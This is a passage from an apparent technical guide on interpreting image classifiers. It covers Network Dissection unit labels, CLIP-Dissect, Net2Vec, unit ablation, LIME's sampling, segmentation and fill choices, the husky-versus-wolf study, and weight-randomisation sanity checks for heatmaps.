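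The overlap is still far larger than chance would produce. If the mask is 0.5 per cent of the collection, the collection has 2 million pixels and lamps cover 1.5 per cent of them. A randomly placed mask of the same size would overlap lamps on about 150 pixels, while this one overlaps them on 3,000. The label therefore supports the claim that the unit's strongest activity falls on lamps far more often than expected by chance, and that lamps fit it better than any other concept in Broden. It does not imply that the unit is active only when a lamp is present, or that every lamp activates it.

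The 70 per cent may be harmless, since an enlarged grid cell can spill over the edges of a small lamp. But the unit may also respond to something else. Bau and colleagues show a unit in GoogLeNet that is active on both white ellipsoids and jets. Because the method keeps only the best-matching concept, anyone relying on a label should also check the next-best matches and look at the mask on several images.

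A unit with a low IoU can still be a useful detector. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examined a VGG-16 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Unit 150 in its last convolutional layer matched airplanes with an IoU of 0.090, close to the score in the lamp example. On ImageNet photographs, a threshold on the unit's highest activation separated airplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 per cent, where guessing would give 50. None of the 365 scene categories was "airplane", so the network learned the detector from scenes such as airfields and hangars.

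The 2020 version of the method uses a threshold of 1 per cent and replaces the human labels with those of a segmentation model, which outlines objects automatically. That model's average IoU on objects is only 23.4 per cent, so errors in its labels can also lower a unit's score. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

### How people judged the labels

Bau and colleagues checked their labels with crowd workers, using an AlexNet trained on scenes. Workers saw 15 images, with the regions that most activated a unit highlighted, and decided whether a phrase described most of those regions. Each phrase came from either Network Dissection or people, and the workers did not know which. The test covered only units for which people had already found a valid description.

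| Layer | Units in the test | Human descriptions judged descriptive (%) | Network Dissection labels judged descriptive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82 | 37 |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76 | 56 |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83 | 54 |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82 | 59 |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91 | 71 |

The labels were best in conv5, but even there workers did not accept about three in ten. If none of the 62 units left out of the test had a good label, the share of good labels for the whole layer would be about 54 per cent. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result in conv1 to Broden's limited set of colours and textures. Zhou and colleagues found that workers accepted 75 per cent of the labels for object units in conv5 but only 39 per cent for texture units. Workers accepted 96 per cent of the human descriptions of the texture units.

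Workers saw only the images that activated a unit most, so this check can miss a label that is too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the problem with six photographs: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Suppose a unit is active only for the dogs and the cat. "Pet" and "animal" both describe all three images, so a rater who sees only those images would accept either label. IoU also counts the animals that did not activate the unit, so it gives "pet" a score of 1 and "animal" a score of 0.5.

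Oikarinen and colleagues ran two tests on 18 ways of scoring labels. They took the correct concept for a unit and either removed half of its labels at random, which made it too narrow, or added random labels until it had twice as many, which made it too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases. IoU fell for 93.6 per cent of units when the concept was too narrow and 99.8 per cent when it was too broad. The measure based only on highly activating images fell for 98.7 per cent of units when the concept was too narrow, but for none when it was too broad.

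So the score that Network Dissection uses to choose labels, IoU, is sounder than the check that people used to validate them, and some of the 71 per cent may be too general. But correlation between a unit's activations and the concept did better than IoU when Oikarinen and colleagues tested how reliably each score ranked right labels above wrong ones, using units whose correct label was known. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.877, IoU 0.814 and the measure based on top images 0.672. They suggest that IoU loses information because it reduces each activation to "high" or "not high".

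### The rotation test

Earlier researchers had suggested that a random mixture of units would look just as meaningful as a single unit, which would make labelling units one by one arbitrary. Bau and colleagues tested this by replacing the 256 units of AlexNet's conv5 with 256 random mixtures of them.

The mixtures came from a rotation, which loses no information. Take two units with activations $a_1$ and $a_2$, the first responding to lamps and the second to grass. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with

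$$b_1 = \frac{a_1 + a_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b_2 = \frac{a_2 - a_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

On a lamp, where the activations are 4 and 0, $b_1$ is 2.83 and $b_2$ is −2.83. On grass, where the activations are 0 and 4, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are both 2.83. Because $b_1$ has the same value on lamps and grass, it matches neither concept well. But $(b_1 - b_2)/\sqrt{2}$ equals $a_1$, and a later layer could undo the rotation and produce the same class scores as before.

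A full random rotation reduced the layer's number of distinct detectors by 80 per cent, and partial rotations reduced it by less. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number fell in both. They also retrained the layers above a rotated and an unrotated version of the same network. Accuracy was 51.7 per cent with the rotation and 51.9 per cent without it, so the network could use the mixed units almost as well as the original ones.

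The test shows that units align with nameable concepts much more often than random directions do, which justifies examining single units. It does not show that each concept has its own unit, because it compares units only with random directions, and a carefully chosen direction might match a concept better than any unit. The number of detectors also cannot measure accuracy, since two networks with identical outputs can differ greatly in how many they have.

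Zhou and colleagues also found that the regions where a random mixture was most active could look convincing. For the concept "head", a mixture's top images seemed highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the best single unit's.

### Which networks have more detectors

Bau and colleagues compared networks by the number of distinct concepts in the last convolutional layer. ResNet had the most, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues later placed DenseNet between ResNet and VGG. The count favours layers with many units, though, and VGG came first relative to the number of units.

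Networks trained on scenes had more detectors than networks trained on single objects, probably because recognising a kitchen or a street involves several kinds of object. Networks trained without human labels, for example by solving image puzzles, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to colour grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input had no colour.

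Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet, although accuracy rose from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation lets the units rotate more easily during training, with an effect like that of the rotation test, but they did not test this directly. ResNets normally use batch normalisation and still had the most detectors, so its effect must depend on the rest of the design. Removing dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, left more texture detectors and fewer object detectors.

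When Bau and colleagues widened conv5 from 256 to 768 units, many more detectors appeared, and accuracy was about half a percentage point lower. Widening it further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, did not add a significant number of new concepts.

Labels also go out of date when a network is trained further, so anyone who fine-tunes a network has to dissect it again. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on objects and continued its training on scenes. Only 139 of the 256 units in conv5 kept their concepts, and one unit that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls.

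### Concepts missing from Broden

A unit that Network Dissection leaves unlabelled may still be meaningful. The method cannot find a concept that is not in its dataset, and Zhou and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects the corner of a room. A unit may also be more specific than any label. One that responds only to the legs of wooden stools would score poorly on "chair" and might remain unlabelled.

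Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, removed the fixed list. Their method relies on CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, which turns both pictures and text into lists of numbers that are similar when the text fits the picture. It has three steps:

1. Use CLIP to measure how well each word on a list, such as the 20,000 most common English words, fits each image in a collection.
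2. Run the same images through the network under study and average each feature map to a single number.
3. Label each unit with the word whose pattern of fit across the images best matches the unit's pattern of activation.

Nobody has to outline objects in the images, so any images and any words will do. Accuracy depends heavily on how patterns are matched in step 3. On final-layer units of a ResNet-50, cosine similarity picked the correct class name for 15.9 per cent of units. A formula that focuses on the 100 most activating images, and lowers the scores of words that also suit other units, reached 95.0 per cent when the word list was the 1,000 class names.

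Final-layer units are convenient for testing labelling methods because their correct labels are the class names. In a network trained on scenes, 267 of these units had a class name that appears in Broden. Using Broden's images and concepts, Oikarinen and Weng's CLIP-Dissect labelled 58.05 per cent of them correctly and Network Dissection 43.82 per cent, although only Network Dissection used Broden's human labels. CLIP-Dissect also labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours.

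Those results probably overstate how well both methods work, because training pushes each final-layer unit, but not earlier units, towards one named class. In an evaluation of 500 random units, the labels were a good match for 65.5 per cent on average. CLIP-Dissect also ignores where in the image a unit is active, which makes colours and textures harder to identify. It relies on what CLIP has learned, so it may fail on specialised images, such as astronomical ones. Network Dissection remains useful when the concept is in the dataset and its location matters.

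*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) used a crowd study to compare five methods for labelling units in image networks. The study tested labels on more than each unit's most activating images, and its sampling methods cut the estimated cost from $108,000 to $720. Linear Explanations, which describes a unit as a weighted combination of several concepts, clearly performed best, so a single word may often be too simple a description.

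*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) adds a step that checks each proposed label against the unit's behaviour. On a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (an image network not built from convolutions), it reports better labels than Network Dissection, CLIP-Dissect and several other methods. The method's developers ran this comparison themselves, and part of their evidence is a measure called the activation rate, which can score hidden units because it doesn't require known correct answers. The result would be more convincing if independent measures agreed.

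### Concepts spread over several units

Network Dissection tests units one at a time, so it misses concepts that several units represent together. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, measured how much this matters. They kept Broden and the 0.5 per cent threshold, but for each concept they learned a weight for every unit in a layer:

$$M(x; w) = \sigma\left(\sum_k w_k \cdot \mathbb{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\right)$$

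$\mathbb{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]$ is 1 wherever unit $k$'s activation exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere, and $\sigma$ turns the weighted sum into a value between 0 and 1. Positions where this value exceeds 0.5 form the predicted region for the concept. Giving one unit a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0 recovers the single-unit case.

In AlexNet's conv5, the learned combination of units outlined the concept at least as well as the best single unit for 75.7 per cent of concepts, and detected whether an image contained the concept at least as well for 88.1 per cent. Most exceptions involved small objects or concepts with few training examples, where the weights were hard to learn. Outlining objects took about 16 units to reach the best performance, materials and parts about 8, and colours about 128.

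A single unit can also respond to several concepts. Unit 66 in conv5 responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, and was not specific to any of them. In many images that contained a dog, the best single unit for dogs never exceeded its threshold. An IoU over the whole dataset does not show these failures, because it adds up the pixels from all images before dividing.

The network may not use a learned combination of units. Fong and Vedaldi trained the weights on labelled examples, which shows that the layer contains the information but not that later layers use it in the same way. For 82 per cent of concepts in conv5, however, units that matched the concept better on their own tended to get larger weights in the combination. A Network Dissection label can therefore identify an important contributor to a concept without identifying all of them.

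### Whether the network uses a labelled unit

A unit can closely match lamps but have no influence on any class score, for example if the next layer gives it weights near zero. Testing its influence requires an intervention. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) removed single units and measured how far accuracy fell for each class. Bau and colleagues extended this approach in 2020 using the scene-recognising VGG-16, whose last convolutional layer has 512 units. They set the output of chosen units to zero, without retraining, and tested whether the network could still tell one class from all the others.

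For "ski resort", the four units whose removal did most damage were detectors of snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" (%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| 4 most important | 64.0 | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 492 least important | 77.7 | 2.1 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent in the middle column and 0.27 per cent in the last. Removing 20 units left the network almost unable to recognise ski resorts but barely affected its overall accuracy. When only those 20 were kept, the network could still recognise most ski resorts but almost nothing else. Across the 365 classes, removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0 per cent on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. The researchers ranked the units on training images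 and measured the effects on separate ones, so the way they selected the units does not explain the result.

This is good evidence that the network depends on a small group of units for each class. It is weaker evidence about the labels, because the researchers chose the units by the damage their removal caused and only then looked at what they detected. A unit labelled "snow" may also respond to other things, and removing it also removes those responses. Units that mattered to many classes tended to match their concepts more closely than units that mattered to one class or none, so a low IoU does not prove that a unit is unimportant to a particular class.

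A second experiment chose units by their labels. It used a generative adversarial network (GAN) trained on photographs of churches to generate similar images. Removing the 20 units that best matched "tree" reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3 per cent across 10,000 generated images. The buildings stayed, and the network filled in walls and windows where trees had hidden them. Removing the units therefore had the effect their label implied. But nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so other units must also have contributed to trees, as Fong and Vedaldi's results would suggest.

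The result does not necessarily apply to a classifier, because a classifier's units respond to trees already in the photograph, whereas a GAN's units help to create them. The equivalent test for a classifier is to pick the units labelled "snow" before measuring any effect, switch them off, and compare the drop in accuracy on ski resorts with the drop from switching off the same number of randomly chosen units.

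## How to explain one image with LIME

LIME explains a prediction using only the network's outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues set out these steps:

1. Choose a class and cut the photograph into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies of the photograph and hide a random subset of the superpixels in each one under a fill such as grey.
3. Run every copy through the network and record the probability of the class.
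4. Give each copy a sample weight, which is higher the more the copy resembles the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the probability from which superpixels are visible, using only a few of them. This is the surrogate model, and it gives each superpixel it uses a weight.
6. Highlight the superpixels with the largest weights.

In an example from the paper that introduced LIME, a network gave a photograph probabilities of 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". LIME explained each class separately by highlighting ten superpixels. The guitar was acoustic, but the superpixels for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which suggested why the network had confused the two.

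### The objective and the default settings

In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate $g$ that best balances accuracy near the photograph $x$ against complexity:

$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_{g \in G}\,\big[\,\Omega(g) + \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x)\,\big]$$

Here $f$ is the network's probability for the class, $G$ is the family of permitted surrogates and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues use linear models and make the penalty infinite for any model with more than $K$ non-zero weights, so $K$ is a hard limit. The other term, $\mathcal{L}$, is a weighted sum of squared errors:

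$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\left(\frac{-D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Each $z$ is an altered copy, and $z'$ is its mask, a list with a 1 for every visible superpixel and a 0 for every hidden one. The kernel $\pi_x$ sets the sample weights. A copy's weight falls as its distance $D$ from the original grows, and the kernel width $\sigma$ controls how quickly it falls.

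The LIME software that most people run differs from the 2016 paper in several ways. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) lists the software's defaults.

| Choice | 2016 paper | Default software |
|---|---|---|
| Which superpixels to hide | picks how many to keep at random, then which ones | hides each with probability 1/2 |
| Fill | grey | the superpixel's own mean colour |
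| Distance | ordinary (L2) distance for images | cosine distance between masks, kernel width 0.25 |
| Surrogate | selects $K$ superpixels with the lasso, then fits least squares | ridge regression on all superpixels |

Lasso regression sets many weights to exactly zero, while ridge regression only shrinks them. The software segments the image with the quick-shift algorithm and makes 1,000 altered copies. Users typically display the five superpixels with the largest positive weights. Two people can both report "a LIME explanation" of the same prediction after running noticeably different procedures.

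### A worked example with three superpixels

Suppose a photograph has three superpixels, showing snow, an animal and trees, and the network gives it a "wolf" probability of 0.90. There are eight possible masks, since each superpixel can be shown or hidden. Hiding the trees never changes the probability, so each row below stands for two masks.

| Visible, with or without trees | Network's "wolf" probability | Surrogate's prediction |
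|---|---|---|
| Neither snow nor animal | 0.10 | 0.075 |
| Snow | 0.70 | 0.725 |
| Animal | 0.20 | 0.225 |
| Snow and animal | 0.90 | 0.875 |

If all eight masks count equally, a superpixel's weight is the average probability when it is visible minus the average when it is hidden. For snow this is 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65. For the animal it is 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15, and for the trees it is 0. The intercept, which is the surrogate's prediction with everything hidden, is 0.075.

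According to the weights, snow raises the "wolf" probability more than four times as much as the animal does. That is a reason to distrust the classifier, even if its answer is correct for this photograph.

R-squared, the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, is 0.99. A linear model is therefore a good summary of these eight outputs. The remainder comes from an interaction between the snow and the animal. Snow adds 0.60 when the animal is hidden and 0.70 when it is visible, and the weight of 0.65 is the average. A high R-squared does not show that the superpixels were well chosen or that the fill was a fair way to remove them.

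### When two superpixels carry the same evidence

Now suppose there are two superpixels, and the output is 0 when both are hidden and 1 otherwise. Covering one at a time never changes the output. LIME also tries the mask that hides both, and if all four masks are weighted equally, it gives each superpixel a weight of 0.5.

The fit is much worse, though, with R-squared falling to 0.67. The intercept is 0.25, so the surrogate predicts 0.25 with both hidden, 0.75 with one visible and 1.25 with both visible, even though a probability can't exceed 1. A user who sees an R-squared this low should treat the two weights as a rough summary and test some combinations directly.

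The weights alone don't show how the network combines the two superpixels. If the network needed both and gave 0 whenever either was missing, LIME would again assign 0.5 to each, and R-squared would again be 0.67. Only the intercept would differ, at −0.25. Covering each highlighted superpixel on its own distinguishes the two cases with two extra runs of the network, because the output drops to 0 if both superpixels are needed and stays the same if either is enough.

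### How many samples are enough

A photograph with 60 superpixels has more than 10¹⁸ possible masks, and LIME tries about 1,000 of them, so a second run draws different masks and gives somewhat different weights. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that as the number of samples grows, the weights converge to a limit that depends only on the network, the photograph and the settings, and they give a formula for this limit. When the kernel is very wide, the formula reduces to the difference between averages used in the worked examples.

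The limit is sensible in simple cases. If a detector responds to a shape inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a weight of 1 and the others get 0. If a model is the sum of two others, its explanation is the sum of theirs. For smooth networks, the weights also resemble those of integrated gradients.

The proof is less helpful about how many samples a user needs. For outputs between 0 and 1, and leaving out a constant factor, the error stays below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \eta$ if

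$$n \gtrsim \epsilon^{-2}\, d^{7}\, e^{4/\nu^2} \log\frac{8d}{\eta}$$

where $d$ is the number of superpixels and $\nu$ is the kernel width. Doubling the number of superpixels multiplies the requirement by at least 128, and at the default width of 0.25 the exponential term alone is about 6 × 10²⁷. This is a number that is certain to be enough, and far fewer samples usually suffice, but it means the theorem guarantees nothing about a run with 1,000.

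A standard regression formula gives a more practical estimate. If the network's outputs scatter around the surrogate's predictions with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the samples far outnumber the superpixels and count equally, each weight has a standard error of about 0.04 with 100 samples and 0.013 with 1,000. Even with 1,000 samples, two superpixels with true weights of 0.05 and 0.04 could easily swap ranks between runs.

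Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, measured how the number of samples affects explanations of three convolutional networks, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs cut into about 49 regions each. They covered each image step by step, once from the least important region and once from the most important. The score was the difference in average class probability between the two orders. LIME's linear fit, without sample weights, scored 6.8 per cent with 50 random samples, 24.1 with 400, and 25.8 with 4,000 or 8,000.

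The result with 50 samples was poor because the surrogate had about as many unknowns as data points, so it fit every output almost exactly and passed the noise on to the weights. Covering one region at a time took about as much computation and scored 13.3. A few hundred samples gave most of the benefit here, but an image cut into 150 regions would need more.

Taking more samples reduces only the random variation between runs. The two-superpixel example used every possible mask, so it had no sampling error, but its R-squared was still 0.67. As the number of samples grows, the map converges to a result that depends on the segmentation, fill and kernel, and that result can be wrong even if it is the same on every run.

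Users can measure how much LIME's explanations vary by repeating it with different random seeds. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey of LIME variants, *Which LIME should I trust?*, that someone who sees an unstable explanation cannot tell whether LIME or the network caused the instability. Repeating LIME on the same photograph and network shows how much comes from LIME itself.

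*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested whether grouping numerical data into bands changed LIME's explanations. LIME's weights changed in all six conditions, but in only two did they change more than they did when LIME was run again. The data were not images, but the same comparison with a repeat run applies to any claim that editing a photograph or retraining a network has changed a LIME map.

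### Kernel width and what counts as local

At the default width, a copy with 10 per cent of its superpixels hidden gets a sample weight of 0.98, one with half hidden gets 0.50, and one with 90 per cent hidden gets 0.02. These weights strongly favour copies close to the original, but the default sampling produces almost no such copies. With 60 superpixels, each hidden with probability 1/2, about 95 per cent of copies have between 37 and 63 per cent of their superpixels hidden. Their sample weights range only from about 0.7 to 0.3.

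A default LIME explanation describes how the network responds to photographs that are about half hidden, so it is only loosely local. The sampling in the 2016 paper produces nearly intact copies more often, because it first picks the number of visible superpixels at random.

Narrowing the kernel makes the fit depend on the few closest copies without creating any closer ones, so the weights become noisier. This is why the width appears in the exponential term of the theorem. *Regional Explanations* (2026) also describes the width as hard to tune when there are many features, which affects stability.

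The width can also change the explanation. In the earlier example, either of two superpixels was sufficient. If those two make up the whole photograph, the default kernel gives the copy with both hidden a sample weight of 0.0003, and each superpixel's weight drops from 0.5 to about 0.001. If the photograph also contains 58 superpixels that do not matter, the same kernel gives the two about 0.49 each, even though the network responds to them in the same way in both cases. A user who changes the width or the number of superpixels should expect the weights to change, and should report both settings.

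### Segmentation

Every pixel in a superpixel gets the same weight, so LIME's explanation cannot be finer than the segmentation. The boundaries also affect the size of the weights. Garreau and Mardaoui show that if a network responds to a shape only when all of it is visible, and the shape spans $p$ superpixels, a wide kernel gives each of them a weight of about $1/2^{p-1}$, which is 1 for a single superpixel, 0.5 for two and 0.06 for five. Even a sliver of the shape in a second superpixel halves the weight.

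In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) compared four segmentation algorithms on a ResNet-50 that recognised malaria in images of blood cells. They used 85 infected cells that the network had classified correctly, each with a single visible sign of infection. For each cell, they measured how much LIME's top superpixel overlapped with the region that people had marked as relevant.

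| Algorithm | How it groups pixels | Average overlap (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| Quick-shift, default | links each pixel to a nearby one in a denser cluster of similar colour and position | 0.52 |
| Felzenszwalb | keeps differences small within a segment and large between neighbouring segments | 0.86 |
| Quick-shift, tuned | as above | 0.89 |
| SLIC | clusters pixels by colour and position around a chosen number of centres | 0.96 |
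| Compact-watershed | grows regions from seed points up to edges in the image, and keeps them compact | 0.98 |

Tuning quick-shift closed about 80 per cent of the gap between its default version and the best algorithm, so the settings mattered more than the choice of algorithm. The overlap measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, and Schallner and colleagues tuned the methods to maximise it, so the scores are a best case. They do not claim that compact-watershed is best in general, and suggest that Felzenszwalb's uneven segments may suit images with large, irregular features.

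Segmentation also affects stability. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) ran LIME on a ResNet-50 that sorted scanned documents into 16 types. They compared superpixels with plain rectangular grids and with boxes around blocks of text located by text-recognition software. The middle column below gives the rank correlation between repeated runs.

| Regions | Agreement between runs | R-squared |
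|---|---|---|
| Quick-shift | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Text boxes with a 4 × 4 grid | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| Text boxes with a 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 |

The number of regions probably explains most of the difference in stability, although Telnoff and colleagues credit much of the improvement to regions that match the structure of a document. The most stable regions came from a 4 × 4 grid that ignores the text, and finer grids made the text boxes less stable. The R-squared values also call for caution, because even the best surrogates left more than 40 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs unexplained.

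The text boxes also made a known shortcut easier to detect. Many documents in this collection carry identification codes that reveal their type, and earlier studies had found that networks rely on them. In a sample of 60 documents, LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important region in 15. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. SLIC had merged the code with the paper around it. Anyone looking for a small shortcut, such as a code, logo or watermark, should check that it has its own region.

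One way to do this is to draw the region by hand. The LIMEcraft tool (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) lets the user outline an object, then segments the inside and the outside separately. Hryniewska et al. recommend it where automatic segmentation tends to fail, such as on noisy images, partly covered objects and zebra stripes. However, people outline what they already suspect, so a hand-drawn segmentation is better for testing a suspicion than for finding a new one.

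### Fill and unrealistic images

LIME never truly removes a superpixel. It replaces it with something else, and the network responds to the replacement. For a network that simply adds up pixel values multiplied by coefficients $\lambda_u$, Garreau and Mardaoui show that the weight of superpixel $j$ is

$$\beta_j = \sum_{u \in J_j} \lambda_u\,(\xi_u - \bar{\xi}_u)$$

where $J_j$ is the set of pixels in the superpixel, $\xi_u$ is the value of pixel $u$ in the photograph and $\bar{\xi}_u$ is its value in the fill. If the two are nearly equal, the weight is close to zero however large the coefficients are.

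The default fill is especially prone to this error. Filling a patch of even, white snow with its own mean colour leaves it almost unchanged. The output of a network that relied on the snow would barely change, so the snow would appear unimportant in LIME's explanation. A grey fill would reveal that reliance, but it has the same weakness for grey objects, as black does for dark ones. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies flood detection in radar images, also cautions that black can be a poor stand-in for absence in some fields.

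A strongly contrasting fill causes a different problem, because it produces images unlike any in the training data. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, inspected 100,000 greyed-out LIME samples made from 200 photographs. The network's top answer for about 20.5 per cent of them was "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood" (a fungus). In one image, the probability of "freight car" fell from 0.832 to 0.003 when grey covered parts of the background, although the freight car was still in view. Such drops partly reflect the image's strange appearance, but LIME attributes them to the hidden regions.

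Grey also leaves an object's outline visible. When Agarwal and Nguyen greyed out the bird in 1,000 photographs, a network still named the right species in 13.3 per cent of them. Blurring the bird instead raised this to 26.4 per cent. They therefore replaced the grey using an inpainter, a generative model that fills gaps in pictures with plausible surroundings, and accuracy dropped to 8.9 per cent.

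LIME-G, a version of LIME that uses an inpainter, was modestly better at locating objects, with an error of 26.55 per cent against 28.05 for LIME. Its heatmaps also changed less when the random seed changed.

A newer comparison found a different result on stability. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, built a similar method, LILI, with a more modern inpainter. They made ten explanations for each of 100 photographs and measured how well the rankings of the ten most important superpixels agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Plain LIME scored 0.889, LILI 0.852 and LIME-G 0.723. Several differences in settings could explain the conflict. Agarwal and Nguyen used grey fill and 500 samples, while Lindl and colleagues used LIME's defaults, including mean-colour fill, which produces less jarring images.

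On a standard measure of realism, where lower is better, LILI's samples scored 6.7, mean-colour samples 30.5 and LIME-G's 56.5, so generated content is not always more realistic than a flat colour.

LILI's explanations were also somewhat better than plain LIME's on a test that crops the image to its most important regions and checks whether the network still recognises the class. The average improvement was 0.19 at LILI's best setting, which is small compared with the interquartile range of about 1.1 across the photographs. In one photograph of a plaster on skin, LIME missed the plaster with all eight simple fills tested, but LILI found it.

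An inpainter has its own faults. In one photograph, the edges of three hidden rose hips were still visible, so the inpainter painted the rose hips back in. Lindl and colleagues solved this by enlarging each hidden region by a few pixels, but the enlarged regions overlap and affect their neighbours' weights. The explanation also depends on a second network, and LILI took nearly three times as long as LIME. A precaution that takes less computation is to run LIME with two contrasting simple fills and distrust any superpixel that matters under only one of them.

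### Effects that no superpixel can express

Some predictions depend on a property of the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Hiding any superpixel leaves the rest of the picture sepia, so no set of visible patches can explain the prediction, even with more samples or a better segmentation. The right test is to change only the tint.

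A large LIME weight on a mole shows that the mole matters, but not whether its colour, outline or size is responsible. Hryniewska and colleagues built LIMEcraft to change these properties one at a time. In a photograph of a common mole, their network gave the correct class a probability of 54.8 per cent. After they changed the mole's colour, the network gave 99.8 per cent to a different benign condition. Melanoma became the most probable class when they enlarged the mole (52.9 per cent), and also when they removed hairs from the picture.

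These edits reveal much more than highlighting the mole would, but they involve one photograph and a network that is only 64.6 per cent accurate. Edited images can be as unrealistic as greyed-out ones, and a specialist has to judge whether a given change should affect the diagnosis.

LIME also doesn't capture how parts of an image are arranged. A network may respond to eyes being above a mouth, but LIME's linear surrogate is based only on whether each is visible. LIME-Aleph, one of the variants that Hryniewska and colleagues describe, adds logical rules about how parts relate to each other.

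### The husky and wolf experiment

To test whether LIME helps people notice a bad classifier, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built one. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. They passed the photographs through the early layers of a pre-trained Inception network and trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on their output. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

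The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions but no explanations. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier had called a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students were asked whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent.

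| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The large increase from 12 to 25 shows that LIME can direct trained people to a flaw that many of them had missed. But before seeing any explanations, 12 students had already suspected the snow and 17 did not trust the classifier. The study had no comparison group that looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so some of the change may have come from having more time to think, or from students feeling that the repeated questions called for a new answer.

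The conditions also favoured LIME. Snow covers a large area, has an obvious name and is easy to separate from an animal, whereas the identification codes in the scanned documents were so small that SLIC could hide them. The researchers already knew about the flaw and could see that the explanations highlighted it.

Most importantly, every student judged a bad classifier. Without a good classifier for comparison, the experiment cannot show whether explanations help people tell good classifiers from bad ones or make them more suspicious of any classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues made that comparison with text, where most participants used the explanations to pick the better of two classifiers, but not with images.

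## How to check an explanation before relying on it

Unlike the developers of the wolf classifier, most users do not know in advance what a correct explanation of their network should highlight, so they can only test whether an explanation behaves as a faithful one would. The first check below can rule out a method altogether, and the last takes the most work.

| Check | What the user needs | Methods it applies to |
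|---|---|---|
| Randomise the weights | the model file | any heatmap method |
| Delete or restore pixels | the network's outputs | any heatmap method |
| Measure the fit and repeat the run | the network's outputs | LIME |
| Plant a cue | training images and the means to train a network | any heatmap method |

### Randomise the weights

A network with random weights has lost everything it learned, so a heatmap that explains what the trained network learned should change when the weights do. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test:

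1. Make a heatmap of a photograph using the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer with random numbers and make the heatmap again.
3. Work down through the network, randomising one more layer each time, until no trained weights are left.
4. Compare each new heatmap with the original.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" applied its weight-randomization test to Inception v3, a large ImageNet network, in 17 stages, and to small networks that classified handwritten digits or items of clothing. It also compared heatmaps from small networks trained on shuffled labels with those from normal training.

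Plain gradients, which measure how much the class score responds to each pixel, passed the test, and so did Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their pictures hardly changed, no matter how many layers had random weights. If a user randomises every layer and the picture still clearly shows the subject of the photograph, the method has failed in the same way.

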